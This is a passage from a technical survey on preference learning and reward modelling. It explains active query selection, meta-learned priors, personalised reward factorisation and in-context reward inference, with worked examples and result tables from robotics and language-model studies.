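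They compared five methods on 12 simulated tasks, mostly robot control, with 60 comparisons each after the initial eight. The table leaves out dropout because it did badly. Dropout switches off random parts of one network, as a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation.

| Method | What it treats as uncertain | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 200 directions in the space of weights | 12 minutes |
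| Ensemble | Which of five trained networks is right | About an hour |
| Laplace | All the weights, near their trained values | 6 hours |
| Last-layer sampling | The last layer's weights | 13 hours |

Last-layer sampling is much slower here than in Bayesian REX because the program retrains the network and samples again after every answer. Last-layer sampling and PreferenceEKF predicted new comparisons about equally well, and both beat the other methods. But robots trained on the different reward models performed about equally well. None of the methods did well at predicting real labels from many crowdworkers, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to disagreement among the workers.

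### Does uncertainty save labels?

The information-gain rule can choose the next question using samples from any of these posteriors. Zhou and Biyik tested whether this helps by scoring how quickly each method's predictions improved. Choosing questions this way instead of at random raised the score by 0.12 for the ensemble, 0.04 for Laplace, 0.03 for last-layer sampling and 0.01 for PreferenceEKF. The PreferenceEKF difference could easily be due to chance.

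When both used chosen questions, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05. With random questions, it would still have beaten an ensemble using chosen ones by about 0.04, so the learning method mattered more here than the choice of questions. Part of PreferenceEKF's lead existed before the first chosen question, probably because it had overfitted the initial eight comparisons less.

The results for language models conflict. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, report clear gains from a rule that statisticians have long used to design experiments, called D-optimality. For each candidate pair, the rule takes the difference x between the two answers' last-layer features and the predicted probability p. It then selects the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of

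sum over pairs of p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The first factor is larger when answers are hard to predict, and the determinant is larger when the questions cover different features. With two features and even odds, asking twice about a difference of (2, 0) gives a determinant of 0, because neither question gives information about the second feature. Asking about (2, 0) and then (0, 2) gives a determinant of 1.

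Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using embeddings from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. D-optimality and a variant that takes earlier answers into account gave the best rankings of new responses, and their results were more stable across five repeated runs. Smaller batches worked better, but even the smallest had 125 comparisons. Other reward models supplied all the answers.

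Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply a Laplace approximation to the roughly 512 weights in the last layer of a reward model. Their program draws one reward function from the posterior and picks the response that scores highest under it. It then picks a second response that is either strong or hard to compare with the first, and a setting α controls the balance between these two criteria. They tested it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another model answering in place of people.

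| Comparisons | Random pairs | Only hard-to-compare rivals (α = 0) | Even mixture (α = 0.5) | Only strong rivals (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400, average of three runs | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500, one run | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

The figures are accuracies on new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. Chosen pairs did better than random ones throughout, but the largest gain comes from a single run, in which the random baseline scored lower than it had with fewer comparisons. That run also used the setting that puts the least weight on uncertainty. Cercola and colleagues report that, on a mathematical test function with five inputs, their method reached the final error of a rival Gaussian-process method 200 queries earlier. The rival also chose its queries, so this result doesn't show how many queries choosing them saves.

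### Why random questions are hard to beat

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from choosing questions rather than picking them at random. They tuned four language models, with up to seven billion parameters, by online direct preference optimisation, in which the model being trained writes new responses, a judge compares some of them, and training continues on the results. The judges ranged from a weak reward model to models in the GPT-5 family. Choosing which pairs to compare did not consistently improve how often the tuned model's responses beat those of the original, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

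The three language-model studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Shen and colleagues | Cercola and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs favoured | Varied, with uncertain answers | A promising response and a strong or hard-to-compare rival | Those with the largest predicted reward gap |
| Uses a posterior | Approximately, for the last layer | Yes, for the last layer | No |
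| Source of responses | A fixed collection | The model in training | The model in training |
| Measure of success | How well the reward model ranks responses | Accuracy of the reward model | Quality of the tuned model's responses |

The most important difference is probably the first. Oh and colleagues' method selects prompts where the model's responses are unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. But if the predicted gap is 3, one answer already has a predicted probability of 95%, so the reply can supply at most 0.29 bits on average. An evenly balanced pair can supply up to one bit. Shen and colleagues included a similar largest-gap rule among their eight, and it did worse than D-optimality. *Random Is Hard to Beat* is therefore good evidence against one popular rule, but not much evidence for or against choosing questions by information gain.

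In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that even D-optimality can waste questions, because it is designed to reduce uncertainty everywhere. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. The first estimate is less precise, but we already know which option the person prefers. Their rule scores each pair by its margin of error minus the size of its estimated gap, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it selects the second.

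In one of Zhao and Jun's examples, each of d questions concerns a separate weight. All the weights are 1 except one, which is a small number ε. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² answers to identify the preferred option in every question, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 20 weights and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 answers versus 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of the 120 are spent on the question where a mistake would matter least, because the person barely prefers one option to the other. Zhao and Jun report better results than existing methods on real preference datasets. They also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate version, but with 20 features its warm-up phase alone would take more than four million comparisons.

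Zhou and Biyik found in work with robots that a better reward model doesn't always produce better behaviour. A high win rate can also be misleading if the judge is weak. With the weakest judge, some of Oh and colleagues' tuned models won over 90% of comparisons even though their scores on standard tests of ability fell by more than ten points.

The baselines also differ in strength. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because a capable model's responses are already relevant and varied. Pythia-70M writes much worse text, so random pairs of its responses may be less informative and leave more room for improvement.

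Choosing pairs did help Oh and colleagues in one case where training was unstable. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using a safety-specific judge, random selection cut its test scores by 9.6 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With chosen pairs, the scores barely changed. Choosing pairs prevented failures here but did not make the model learn faster.

### What a posterior can't supply

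In their main tests, Zhou and Biyik tested each method with 60 questions, while Shen and colleagues and Cercola and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of comparisons. In all three studies, programs supplied the answers. A person who answers only 20 questions leaves far more unknown. As with the robot's eight features, each answer reduces uncertainty about the weights in only one direction. If a reward model has 4,096 equally uncertain features, at least 99.5% of the initial uncertainty about the weights therefore remains after 20 answers, no matter how well the program chooses its questions.

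Random questions are also nearly as good as chosen ones in this case. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, so 20 random questions hardly overlap, and the program can improve on them only by finding larger differences. In two dimensions, random questions often repeat each other, so choosing well helps more. The contrast is less extreme in practice because real features aren't equally uncertain, but choosing questions should help most once something else has narrowed the possibilities.

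PreferenceEKF's 200 directions don't do this narrowing. Zhou and Biyik found that random directions worked as well or better when there were enough of them, which suggests that the subspace reduces computation but holds little information about what people want. PreferenceEKF's prior is still centred on zero and equally wide in every direction. The posterior can measure how uncertain it is what someone wants, but only her answers reduce that uncertainty, and there are too few of them.

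Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an assistant has drafted an email and could switch to a second draft that differs only in tone, which the person's answers didn't cover. The predicted gain from switching averages zero, and its 5th percentile is well below zero, so a cautious assistant keeps the first draft. If it had written the drafts in the opposite order, it would have kept the other one. To choose better, it needs either her answer to a question about tone or evidence of how people like her usually feel about it.

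## Learning the prior from earlier tasks and other people, from 2019

A system can learn what people tend to prefer in tone from earlier users' answers. Those answers show which tastes are common and which tend to go together, so the system needs only a few answers from a new person to place her within that pattern. Researchers had already used hierarchical Bayes to do this for part-worths. From 2019, they did the same for neural networks, first in robotics with data from other tasks, and later in language models with data from other people.

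### Learning where to start

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a widely used algorithm from 2017, searches for starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary training give good results on any of the tasks. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kelvin Xu and colleagues applied MAML to inverse reinforcement learning. They used demonstrations of earlier tasks to find a starting reward function, which they then adjusted to a new task using a few demonstrations of it.

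The starting weights act as a prior because a short training run can't move far from them. The laptop example combined a population average of 1.0 with a respondent's own estimate of 3.0 to get 1.4. A program that starts at 1.0 and takes one training step covering a fifth of the distance to 3.0 also reaches 1.4. Each further step weakens the prior's influence. The result is a single estimate, without the measure of uncertainty that a posterior provides.

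The best starting point can differ from the best compromise between the earlier tasks. Suppose the ideal value of some weight is 0 in task A and 4 in task B, and one training step closes 90% of the gap in A but only 20% in B. If the losses are quadratic, a model that never adapts should set the weight to about 0.7. A model that will take one step should start at about 3.7, because one step brings the weight down to about 0.4 in task A, and 3.7 is already close to the ideal value for task B.

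In 2019, Lantao Yu and colleagues instead trained a network to summarise a demonstration as a short list of numbers, which they gave to a shared reward function as an extra input. Later methods for language models use both ideas.

### Twenty times fewer queries

Hejna and Sadigh applied MAML to comparisons. Let ψ be the weights of the reward model, Dᵢ the comparisons from earlier task i, and L the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which is lower when the model gives the observed answers a higher probability. The inner update adapts the model to one task:

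ψᵢ′ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

The outer update then changes the starting weights so that the adapted models do better:

ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψᵢ′, Dᵢ)

Here α and β are step sizes, and ∇ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The outer update accounts for how changing ψ affects the result of the inner update. For a new task, the program applies only the inner update, using the new answers.

The earlier data came from ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Hejna and Sadigh then tested the method on six new ones, where a program supplied the answers, and on four tasks where a person did.

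| New task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a window, closing a door | 200 each | A program |
| Unlocking a door, pressing a button | 500 each | A program |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | A program |
| Sweeping an object into a target | 2,500 | A program |
| Moving a point to a hidden goal | 36 | A person |
| Reaching a hidden goal with a simple arm | 48 | A person |
| Closing a window | 64 | A person |
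| Closing a door | 100 | A person |

In the first six tests, the answer budgets were a twentieth of the largest that PEBBLE's developers had used. The robots still succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned little from so few answers. On three of the tasks, half as many answers worked nearly as well. After each batch of answers, the program went back to the pre-trained weights and adapted them to all the answers so far, which worked better than continuing from the latest weights.

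However, the method first needed 1.5 million labeled comparisons from ten earlier tasks, each with 25 variations and 6,000 comparisons per variation. A simulator can label these automatically if every earlier task already has a reward function. If people had to label them, the method would save labels overall only after more than 60 new tasks like opening a drawer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, retested the method with much less data, using 100 human labels on each of three earlier tasks in most tests, and 100 on the new one. The method did poorly throughout. They attribute this to the shortage of data from earlier tasks. They say the original study used roughly ten thousand labels from such tasks, but Hejna and Sadigh describe using 1.5 million.

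The four tests with people were small. One expert, who knew the method and the tasks, answered all the questions. The program initially chose pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, but a person often saw no difference between the two. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let the user skip questions, and chose half of the window and door questions at random. With 64 comparisons the robot learned to close the window, which PEBBLE failed to do at all.

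Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, tried the reaching task, and everyone did better with the pre-trained model than with PEBBLE. Performance fell once fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. This may be partly because the program kept training until the model matched 95% of the answers, so if more than 5% were wrong, the model had to learn some of the mistakes.

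Hejna and Sadigh also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. When reaching for a goal, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres away on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. This is a clear improvement, but the average was still outside the 2.5 centimetres they had defined as success.

### A posterior over past users

When the aim is to learn a person's taste, each earlier person takes the place of an earlier task. The simplest version is the one that Peng and colleagues used for app screens. It treats each past user as a hypothesis about the new one. If π(d) is the current weight on past user d, then after the new user gives answer c to question x,

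new π(d) = π(d) × P(c given x, d) / (the sum of the same product over all past users)

This is Bayes' rule with past users as the hypotheses, instead of reward functions. Suppose three past users, Ana, Ben and Chloe, start with equal weights. The new user chooses a light screen over a dark one, a plain one over an illustrated one, and a spacious one over a compact one.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
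| Chance of choosing light | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of choosing plain | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance of choosing spacious | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of all three answers | 0.288 | 0.168 | 0.028 |
| Weight after one answer | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Weight after two answers | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Weight after three answers | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Now the system has to predict whether she would prefer a menu at the bottom of the screen or at the top. Ana would choose the bottom with probability 0.9, Ben with 0.2 and Chloe with 0.5. The predicted probability that she would choose the bottom is 0.53 with equal weights and 0.63 with the updated weights. It rose, even though none of her answers was about menus, because her answers resembled Ana's and Ana likes menus at the bottom.

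The program needs few answers because it has few hypotheses to distinguish. Identifying one person among 20 takes 4.3 bits. Peng and colleagues choose each question by its information gain about which past users the new user resembles. New screens are rarely identical to old ones, so the program finds the 100 most similar pairs in its records and combines the past users' choices on them, giving more weight to more similar pairs and to people with higher π.

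Peng and colleagues tested this by treating each of their 20 participants in turn as the new user. The model predicted 61.12% of choices correctly with no answers from that person and 62.05% after eight. A general-purpose model for judging app screens, which had no access to the other participants' choices, reached 56.46%. Most of the improvement therefore came from other people's data, since the person's own answers added less than one percentage point. Eight answers were still more useful to Peng's model than as training data for a network. Training the general model on the other participants' choices and then adjusting its weights using the new user's eight answers gave about 59%.

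The method came first in the online test with 12 new users, but the test doesn't show how much each of these two sources of information contributed. The method won 60.4% of its comparisons. Its closest rival, which chose from the same 16 candidate screens using the user's written description, won 50.9%. No version of the method weighted all past users equally, so some of its advantage may have come from information about what people generally like.

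### Inferring a user vector

A list of past users would be unwieldy with a million people, and it can represent someone who falls between them only as a mixture. Variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead describes each person with a user vector, z, which is a short list of numbers. A shared reward model takes z as an extra input, so the reward for response y to prompt x becomes r(x, y, z) and can differ between people.

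An encoder, which is another neural network, reads a person's comparisons and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in z. Researchers train both networks together on many people's data to maximise

average log-probability of her answers − β × KL(encoder's distribution for z, standard bell curve)

where the average is over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from the prior. After training, the encoder needs only one pass over a new person's answers to produce an approximate posterior. This is called amortised inference, because the computation went into training the encoder in advance.

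With only a few answers, the penalty can be larger than the benefit. Suppose z is a single number, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder outputs mean 1 and variance 0.25. The divergence is 1.18 bits. If knowing z raises the probability of each observed answer from 0.6 to 0.7, it saves 0.22 bits per answer, or 1.11 bits over five answers and 2.22 over ten. With β = 1, the saving exceeds the penalty for ten answers but not for five. An encoder trained on people with five answers each may therefore learn to output the same distribution for everyone, a failure called posterior collapse. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, cite evidence that variational preference learning fails in this way when feedback is sparse.

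Katarzyna Kobalczyk and colleagues used neural processes instead in 2024. In its simplest form, a neural process encodes each example separately, averages the results and gives the average to the predictor:

z = (h(answer 1) + … + h(answer n)) / n, reward = g(x, y, z)

The order of the answers makes no difference, and the model accepts any number of them. But a plain average is the same for one answer as for ten identical ones, so a model that needs to distinguish weak evidence from strong must get the number of answers some other way.

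### Weights on shared rewards

In both of these methods, the networks can use z however they like. Reward factorisation restricts it to a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y)

Each φ is a basis reward, a scoring function shared by everyone, and the weights w are specific to one person. A robot's reward over hand-written features has the same form, but here the basis rewards are neural networks trained on comparisons from everyone in the training data. One might give higher scores to short answers and another to formal ones, but some may not match any quality a person could name.

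LoRe, a method from 2025, jointly learns the basis rewards and the earlier people's weights. For a new person, it keeps the basis fixed and fits only her weights, which can't be negative and must add up to one. With eight basis rewards, this leaves seven unknown numbers. By the earlier rule of four comparisons per dimension, she would need to answer about 28 comparisons before the model could predict her preferences with 75% accuracy from her answers alone.

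PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also fits a weighted sum. It penalises large weights and finds its initial basis with singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarise a large table with a few underlying patterns.

PAL represents people as mixtures too, but starts from ideal points like those in Jamieson and Nowak's ranking method. Each prototype k has an ideal point pₖ, a person's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes' points, and a response gets a higher reward the closer it is to that point. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the gap between two responses with positions a and b is

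|b|² − |a|² + 2(a − b) · (w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K)

When the weights add up to one, this is the weighted average of the gaps each prototype would give on its own. PAL's predictions then have the same form as a factorised reward, even though the model looks different.

Fitting even a few weights to a few answers can make predictions worse than not personalising at all. Lee and colleagues tested PReF on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated people whose true preferences are different mixtures of ten existing reward models. In the version with the most varied tastes, PReF's accuracy was 94.4% for people in the training data, who had each supplied 45 comparisons, but 81.1% for new people, who had each supplied nine. A single reward model for everyone reached 90.5% on the new people, 9.4 percentage points higher than PReF.

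### A better start for each person

Lee and colleagues' result suggests that new people need a better prior on their weights. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, provide one by applying MAML to the weights, a method they call Meta Reward Modeling. Everyone starts from the same weights w₀, and one training step on a person's comparisons gives her own:

w = w₀ − α ∇L(w₀, her comparisons)

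During training, the program takes this step using 10% of each earlier person's data and checks the result on the other 90%. It then changes both w₀ and the basis rewards to improve the predictions on that 90%. Training therefore matches the later task, which is to predict most of a person's choices from a few of them.

Ordinary MAML minimises the average loss, which can sacrifice people with unusual tastes. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each person's loss ℓ by

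1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − τ) / γ))

where τ is a threshold near the middle of the losses in the current batch and γ is 0.5. Someone whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and someone 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, the full method predicted 64.9% of new people's choices. Fitting everyone's weights separately, without MAML, lowered this to 63.1%, while giving everyone equal importance lowered it only to 64.5%. The learned starting point therefore improved accuracy more than giving difficult cases extra importance did.

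Cai and colleagues used only two basis rewards, and adding more made no noticeable difference. People's tastes in chatbot answers surely differ in more than two ways, but a few comparisons from each person probably aren't enough to reveal the others.

### Uncertainty about the weights

LoRe, PReF and Meta Reward Modeling each give a person a single set of weights. Lee and colleagues add a measure of uncertainty. In their method, an encoder turns each of the person's answers into a Gaussian over a user vector with 64 numbers. The program then combines the Gaussians by precision, as in the laptop example. For each number in the vector,

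mean = (sum of μᵢ / σᵢ²) / (sum of 1 / σᵢ²), variance = 1 / (sum of 1 / σᵢ²)

The variance falls with every answer, even when the answers conflict. Two answers with variance 1 that point to 2 and −2 give a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, the same as if both had pointed to 0.

Each basis reward has a Gaussian in the same space. The program gives more weight to basis rewards whose Gaussians are closer to the person's in both mean and spread. A person about whom little is known has a wide Gaussian, so the program gives more weight to basis rewards with wide Gaussians. Ordinary Bayesian inference would instead keep her weights close to the population average.

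To predict a choice, the program calculates how much each basis reward favours response A over B, then takes the weighted mean m and variance v of these gaps:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

Here π is the constant 3.14. Suppose two basis rewards have equal weight. If both give A an advantage of 1, then m is 1, v is 0 and the prediction is 0.73. If one gives A an advantage of 3 and the other gives B an advantage of 1, m is still 1 but v is 4, and the prediction falls to 0.65. The same formula applies during training, so pairs on which the basis rewards disagree have less influence.

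However, v measures disagreement between the basis rewards rather than ignorance about the person. It has the same value when she is known to care equally about brevity and formality as when the system weights them equally for lack of information. Asking her more questions would help only in the second case.

The probabilities became more reliable on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a single shared reward model. On one version of Reddit TLDR, a dataset of people's choices between summaries of forum posts, the gap was slightly larger than the shared model's, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6.

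Lee and colleagues also learn the prior on user vectors, by averaging the Gaussians of all the basis rewards. Replacing this learned prior with a standard Gaussian reduced accuracy on new people from 61.6% to 60.3% on PRISM, and from 62.4% to 60.8% on Reddit TLDR.

### Results on PRISM and Reddit TLDR

Both 2026 studies train on half the people in each dataset and test on the other half. In Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, 623 new people supply about ten comparisons each on average. Reddit TLDR has only 40 people. Each new person supplies 50 comparisons, and each of the 20 earlier people supplies 100 or 150. The table gives accuracy on new people and, for Reddit TLDR, uses the results with 150 comparisons from each earlier person.

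| Method | PRISM, small model | PRISM, Skywork | Reddit TLDR, small model | Reddit TLDR, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 60.2% | 64.2% | 60.4% | 68.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.8% | 64.0% | 56.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 61.4% | 60.6% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 59.7% | 63.1% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Variational reward factorisation | 61.6% | not tested | 62.4% | not tested |
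| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 64.9% | not tested | 69.5% |

Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while Cai and colleagues used embeddings from Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model with eight billion. The differences between the two sets of columns are mostly larger than those within each set, so a good general reward model seems to matter more here than personalisation. However, the two studies also prepared the data differently.

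The older personalised methods often did worse than one reward model for everyone. The two newest did 0.7 to 2 percentage points better. Cai and colleagues report slightly higher figures, 65.2% and 69.8%, using embeddings from a newer version of Skywork-Reward, but the methods they compare against mostly used the older embeddings.

When each earlier person supplied 100 comparisons instead of 150, Meta Reward Modeling fell to 69.0% on Reddit TLDR and the shared model fell to 67.8%. The new person supplied 50 comparisons in both cases.

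Lee and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons each method received from a new person on PRISM, from one to nine. Their method was the most accurate throughout, and its lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9%. One comparison contains very little information about a person, so most of that lead probably comes from a better prior. Cai and colleagues found that all the methods they tested this way improved with more comparisons, but LoRe improved noticeably only with a larger number.

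Personalisation helped more when tastes varied more. On the most varied version of PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues' method reached 95.1% accuracy on new people, compared with 90.5% for the shared model. The dataset suits the method because the simulated people's preferences are constructed as weighted sums. Each test also pairs a person's best and worst responses out of eight, which makes the choices easier to predict.

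### People unlike anyone in the training data

In all these tests, the new people came from the same population as the earlier ones, so a method can do well and still fail for someone whose tastes nobody in the training data shares.

Cai and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new people on PRISM was 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be mostly chance. Suppose the model had the same 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for everyone, and each person had nine test pairs, about as many as in Lee and colleagues' version of the data. The worst tenth would then average about 37% by chance. Finding people with unusual tastes would take many more comparisons from each person.

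A mixture of past users can only produce predictions within the range of those users' own probabilities. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all choose a screen with probability 0.8 or more, the model predicts at least 0.8 for everyone, whatever the new person answers. PAL and LoRe have a similar limit because they take weighted averages. If every prototype or basis reward favours polite answers, no set of weights can represent someone who dislikes politeness. A method that allows negative weights can reverse a taste, but it can't represent one that is missing from the basis.

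An encoder has no such strict limit, but it has learned only from the people in its training data. If someone gives a combination of answers that was not in that data, the encoder may output a narrow distribution centered on the wrong preferences. If the encoder has collapsed, it treats that person as average.

A learned starting point is more flexible in principle, since enough training steps can move the weights a long way. But a few answers are only enough evidence for a few steps, which leave the model close to the typical person. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones. They saw a mild version of this problem in a task where the robot had to close a door. The pre-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, although it could have just slammed its arm into the door. PEBBLE made reasonable progress on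 this task without any earlier data.

Wang and colleagues try to detect unfamiliar cases. Their robots get no human answers on the new task, so the program guesses each answer from similar pairs in earlier tasks. It also tries to reconstruct each new pair with a network trained on the earlier ones, and reduces the influence of badly reconstructed pairs. It multiplies a pair's influence by 0.37 if the error equals the average for the earlier data, and by 0.05 if the error is three times that average. This prevents the program from relying on doubtful guesses, but it can't supply the missing answers.

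Bayes' rule makes the weights add up to one however badly every past user fits, so the weights alone can't reveal a poor fit. Suppose the new app user had chosen the dark, illustrated and spacious screens. The model would give Ben a weight of 0.64, more than it gave Ana in the original example, even though Ben usually prefers light screens. Before seeing these answers, the model would have given them a probability of only 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the original answers.

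One remedy is to add the hypothesis that she is unlike any of the past users and chooses each screen with probability 0.5. If this hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.1, it falls to 0.08 after the original answers and rises to 0.21 after the stranger ones. The prediction about menus then moves closer to 0.5, as it should. But three answers can only roughly double the probability that she is unlike past users, and they don't show what she wants instead.

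## Reward inference from examples in a language model's prompt, from 2023

A language model can replace both the encoder and the user vector. A developer puts a person's earlier comparisons in the prompt, marks which answer the person preferred in each, and asks the model which answer in a new pair the person would prefer. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same for everyone, so a new person requires no extra training. In 2023 Siyan Zhao and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict from a few examples how a group of people would answer survey questions. Later methods apply the idea to individuals and open-ended text.

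### Learning Bayes' rule by prediction

Suppose developers train a model on comparisons made by thousands of people. At each step, they put a few of one person's comparisons in the prompt and ask for the probability that she prefers A to B in another pair she compared. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave her actual answer.

Of the readers described earlier, 60% pick the shorter answer with probability 0.8, 30% with probability 0.2 and 10% with probability 0.5. Out of 1,000 such readers, about 421 will pick the shorter answer in both of two examples, and about 322 of those will pick it a third time. The prediction with the lowest average penalty after two such examples is therefore 322/421, or about 0.77. Bayes' rule gives the same number, but the model can reach it by learning what usually comes next, without being given the rule, the prior or the three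 hypotheses.

In general, the best prediction is

P(A over B, given the examples) = sum over reward functions r of P(A over B, given r) × P(r, given the examples)

The posterior predictive averages the predictions of the candidate reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability. In-context learning can be a form of amortised inference because the training population supplies the prior and one pass through the network replaces the calculation.

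The argument assumes that the network has trained for long enough and that the new person resembles the people in its training data. It also covers only single predictions, which can't show whether the person is indifferent between two options or the network doesn't know which one they prefer.

Reward models seem to need training with examples in their prompts before they can benefit from such examples. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) added examples to the prompts of two ordinary reward models without this training. With 64 examples, accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 70.2% to 67.8% for one model and from 68.2% to 64.9% for the other.

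### Training on invented users

Few datasets contain many comparisons from each of many people. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation) instead trains on more than a million comparisons by fictional users generated by language models.

At each training step, the program samples one invented user, puts some of her comparisons in the prompt and holds others back. As in direct preference optimisation, the implicit reward of an answer depends on how much more probable the tuned model makes it than the original model does. Let h be the logarithm of that ratio for the preferred answer, minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The loss is

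(h − 1/(2β))²

where β is a constant. The penalty isn't logarithmic, but the Bayesian argument still works. If a share p of the people who gave the same examples prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the value of h for A over B is (2p − 1)/(2β). So h still carries the posterior prediction, on a different scale.

The invented users must differ, and each must be consistent. To get varied answers to a question such as what to do in San Francisco this weekend, the program first generates several viewpoints, such as visiting museums or going on a hike, and then writes an answer from each. This produced more variety than sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. If a user's description doesn't determine which answer she would prefer, the program adds a detail and keeps it for later questions.

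*FSPO* covers three kinds of task. In the first, users want positive or negative reviews of films and books, either short or long. In the second, they want explanations suited to their education. The third is general question answering for 1,500 invented people, who differ in age, sex, location and interests. Telling all 1,500 apart would take at least 11 comparisons, but the model doesn't need to distinguish between people who would like the same answers.

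The model can also write a description of the user before answering her question. Developers train this step by rewarding descriptions close to the true one, which they know because they invented the user. According to *FSPO*, this brings performance up to the level of a model that receives the true description. The description is a hypothesis about the user in plain language, so she could read and correct it.

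In the latest results, the personalised answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time for synthetic users and 70% of the time for real ones. Some of the drop may come from the tasks, since the first figure is an average over all three kinds of task and the second covers only open-ended questions. But we should expect a drop anyway. The prior is a language model's representation of how people differ, and the synthetic users fit it perfectly because they came from it. The 70% rate with real users suggests that the representation is good enough to be useful.

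### A Beta distribution for each pair

Hong and colleagues add an explicit measure of confidence. Their method, Variational In-Context Reward Modeling, estimates the probability that answer A beats answer B by the standard the examples illustrate. It gives this estimate as a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between zero and one, rather than as a single value.

The network reads the examples and one answer at a time, and outputs two numbers for each answer, a utility u and a confidence score s. It combines them as

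μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

τ = log(1 + exp(s_A)) + log(1 + exp(s_B)) + 1

and the distribution of z is Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ). Its mean is μ, which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The concentration τ controls how tightly the distribution gathers around that mean. If μ is 0.8, the standard deviation of z is 0.16 when τ is 5 and 0.06 when τ is 50.

Let A be the answer that won in the training data, N the number of examples in the prompt and λ a constant. The loss is

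−(ψ(μτ) − ψ(τ)) + (λ/N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) from Beta(1, 1))

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large values. The first part is minus the average of log z, so it falls as the network gives the winning answer a higher probability. The second part penalizes divergence from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), under which every value of z is equally likely. With μ at 0.8 and τ at 5, the first part is 0.25 and the divergence is 0.64. If λ is 1, the total is 0.89 with one example and 0.29 with sixteen, so the penalty matters much less in longer prompts.

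Hong and colleagues prove that this loss has a single lowest point. The proof rewrites the loss as a constant plus a multiple of the divergence from Beta(1 + N/λ, 1), which is zero only when the two distributions match. The optimum is therefore

τ = 2 + N/λ, μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 1, μ is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 17/18, or about 0.944, for sixteen examples. The penalty keeps the reward gap finite, whereas maximum likelihood with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss pushes μ towards 1 and the gap towards infinity.

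### Is this a posterior?

The optimum has the same form as the earlier rule of adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. That rule gives 17/18 for a player who has won sixteen games out of sixteen. But the person's sixteen examples concern other questions, and Hong and colleagues describe them as evidence about a shared standard, not as repeated observations of the new pair, A and B.

Training provides only one outcome for the new pair. Starting from a uniform prior, Bayes' rule would turn that outcome into Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3, and the loss has this optimum when λ/N is 1. With sixteen examples and λ = 1, the schedule gives the outcome the weight of sixteen observations. The main experiments used λ = 0.1, which gives it the weight of 160 and moves the optimum for μ to 0.994.

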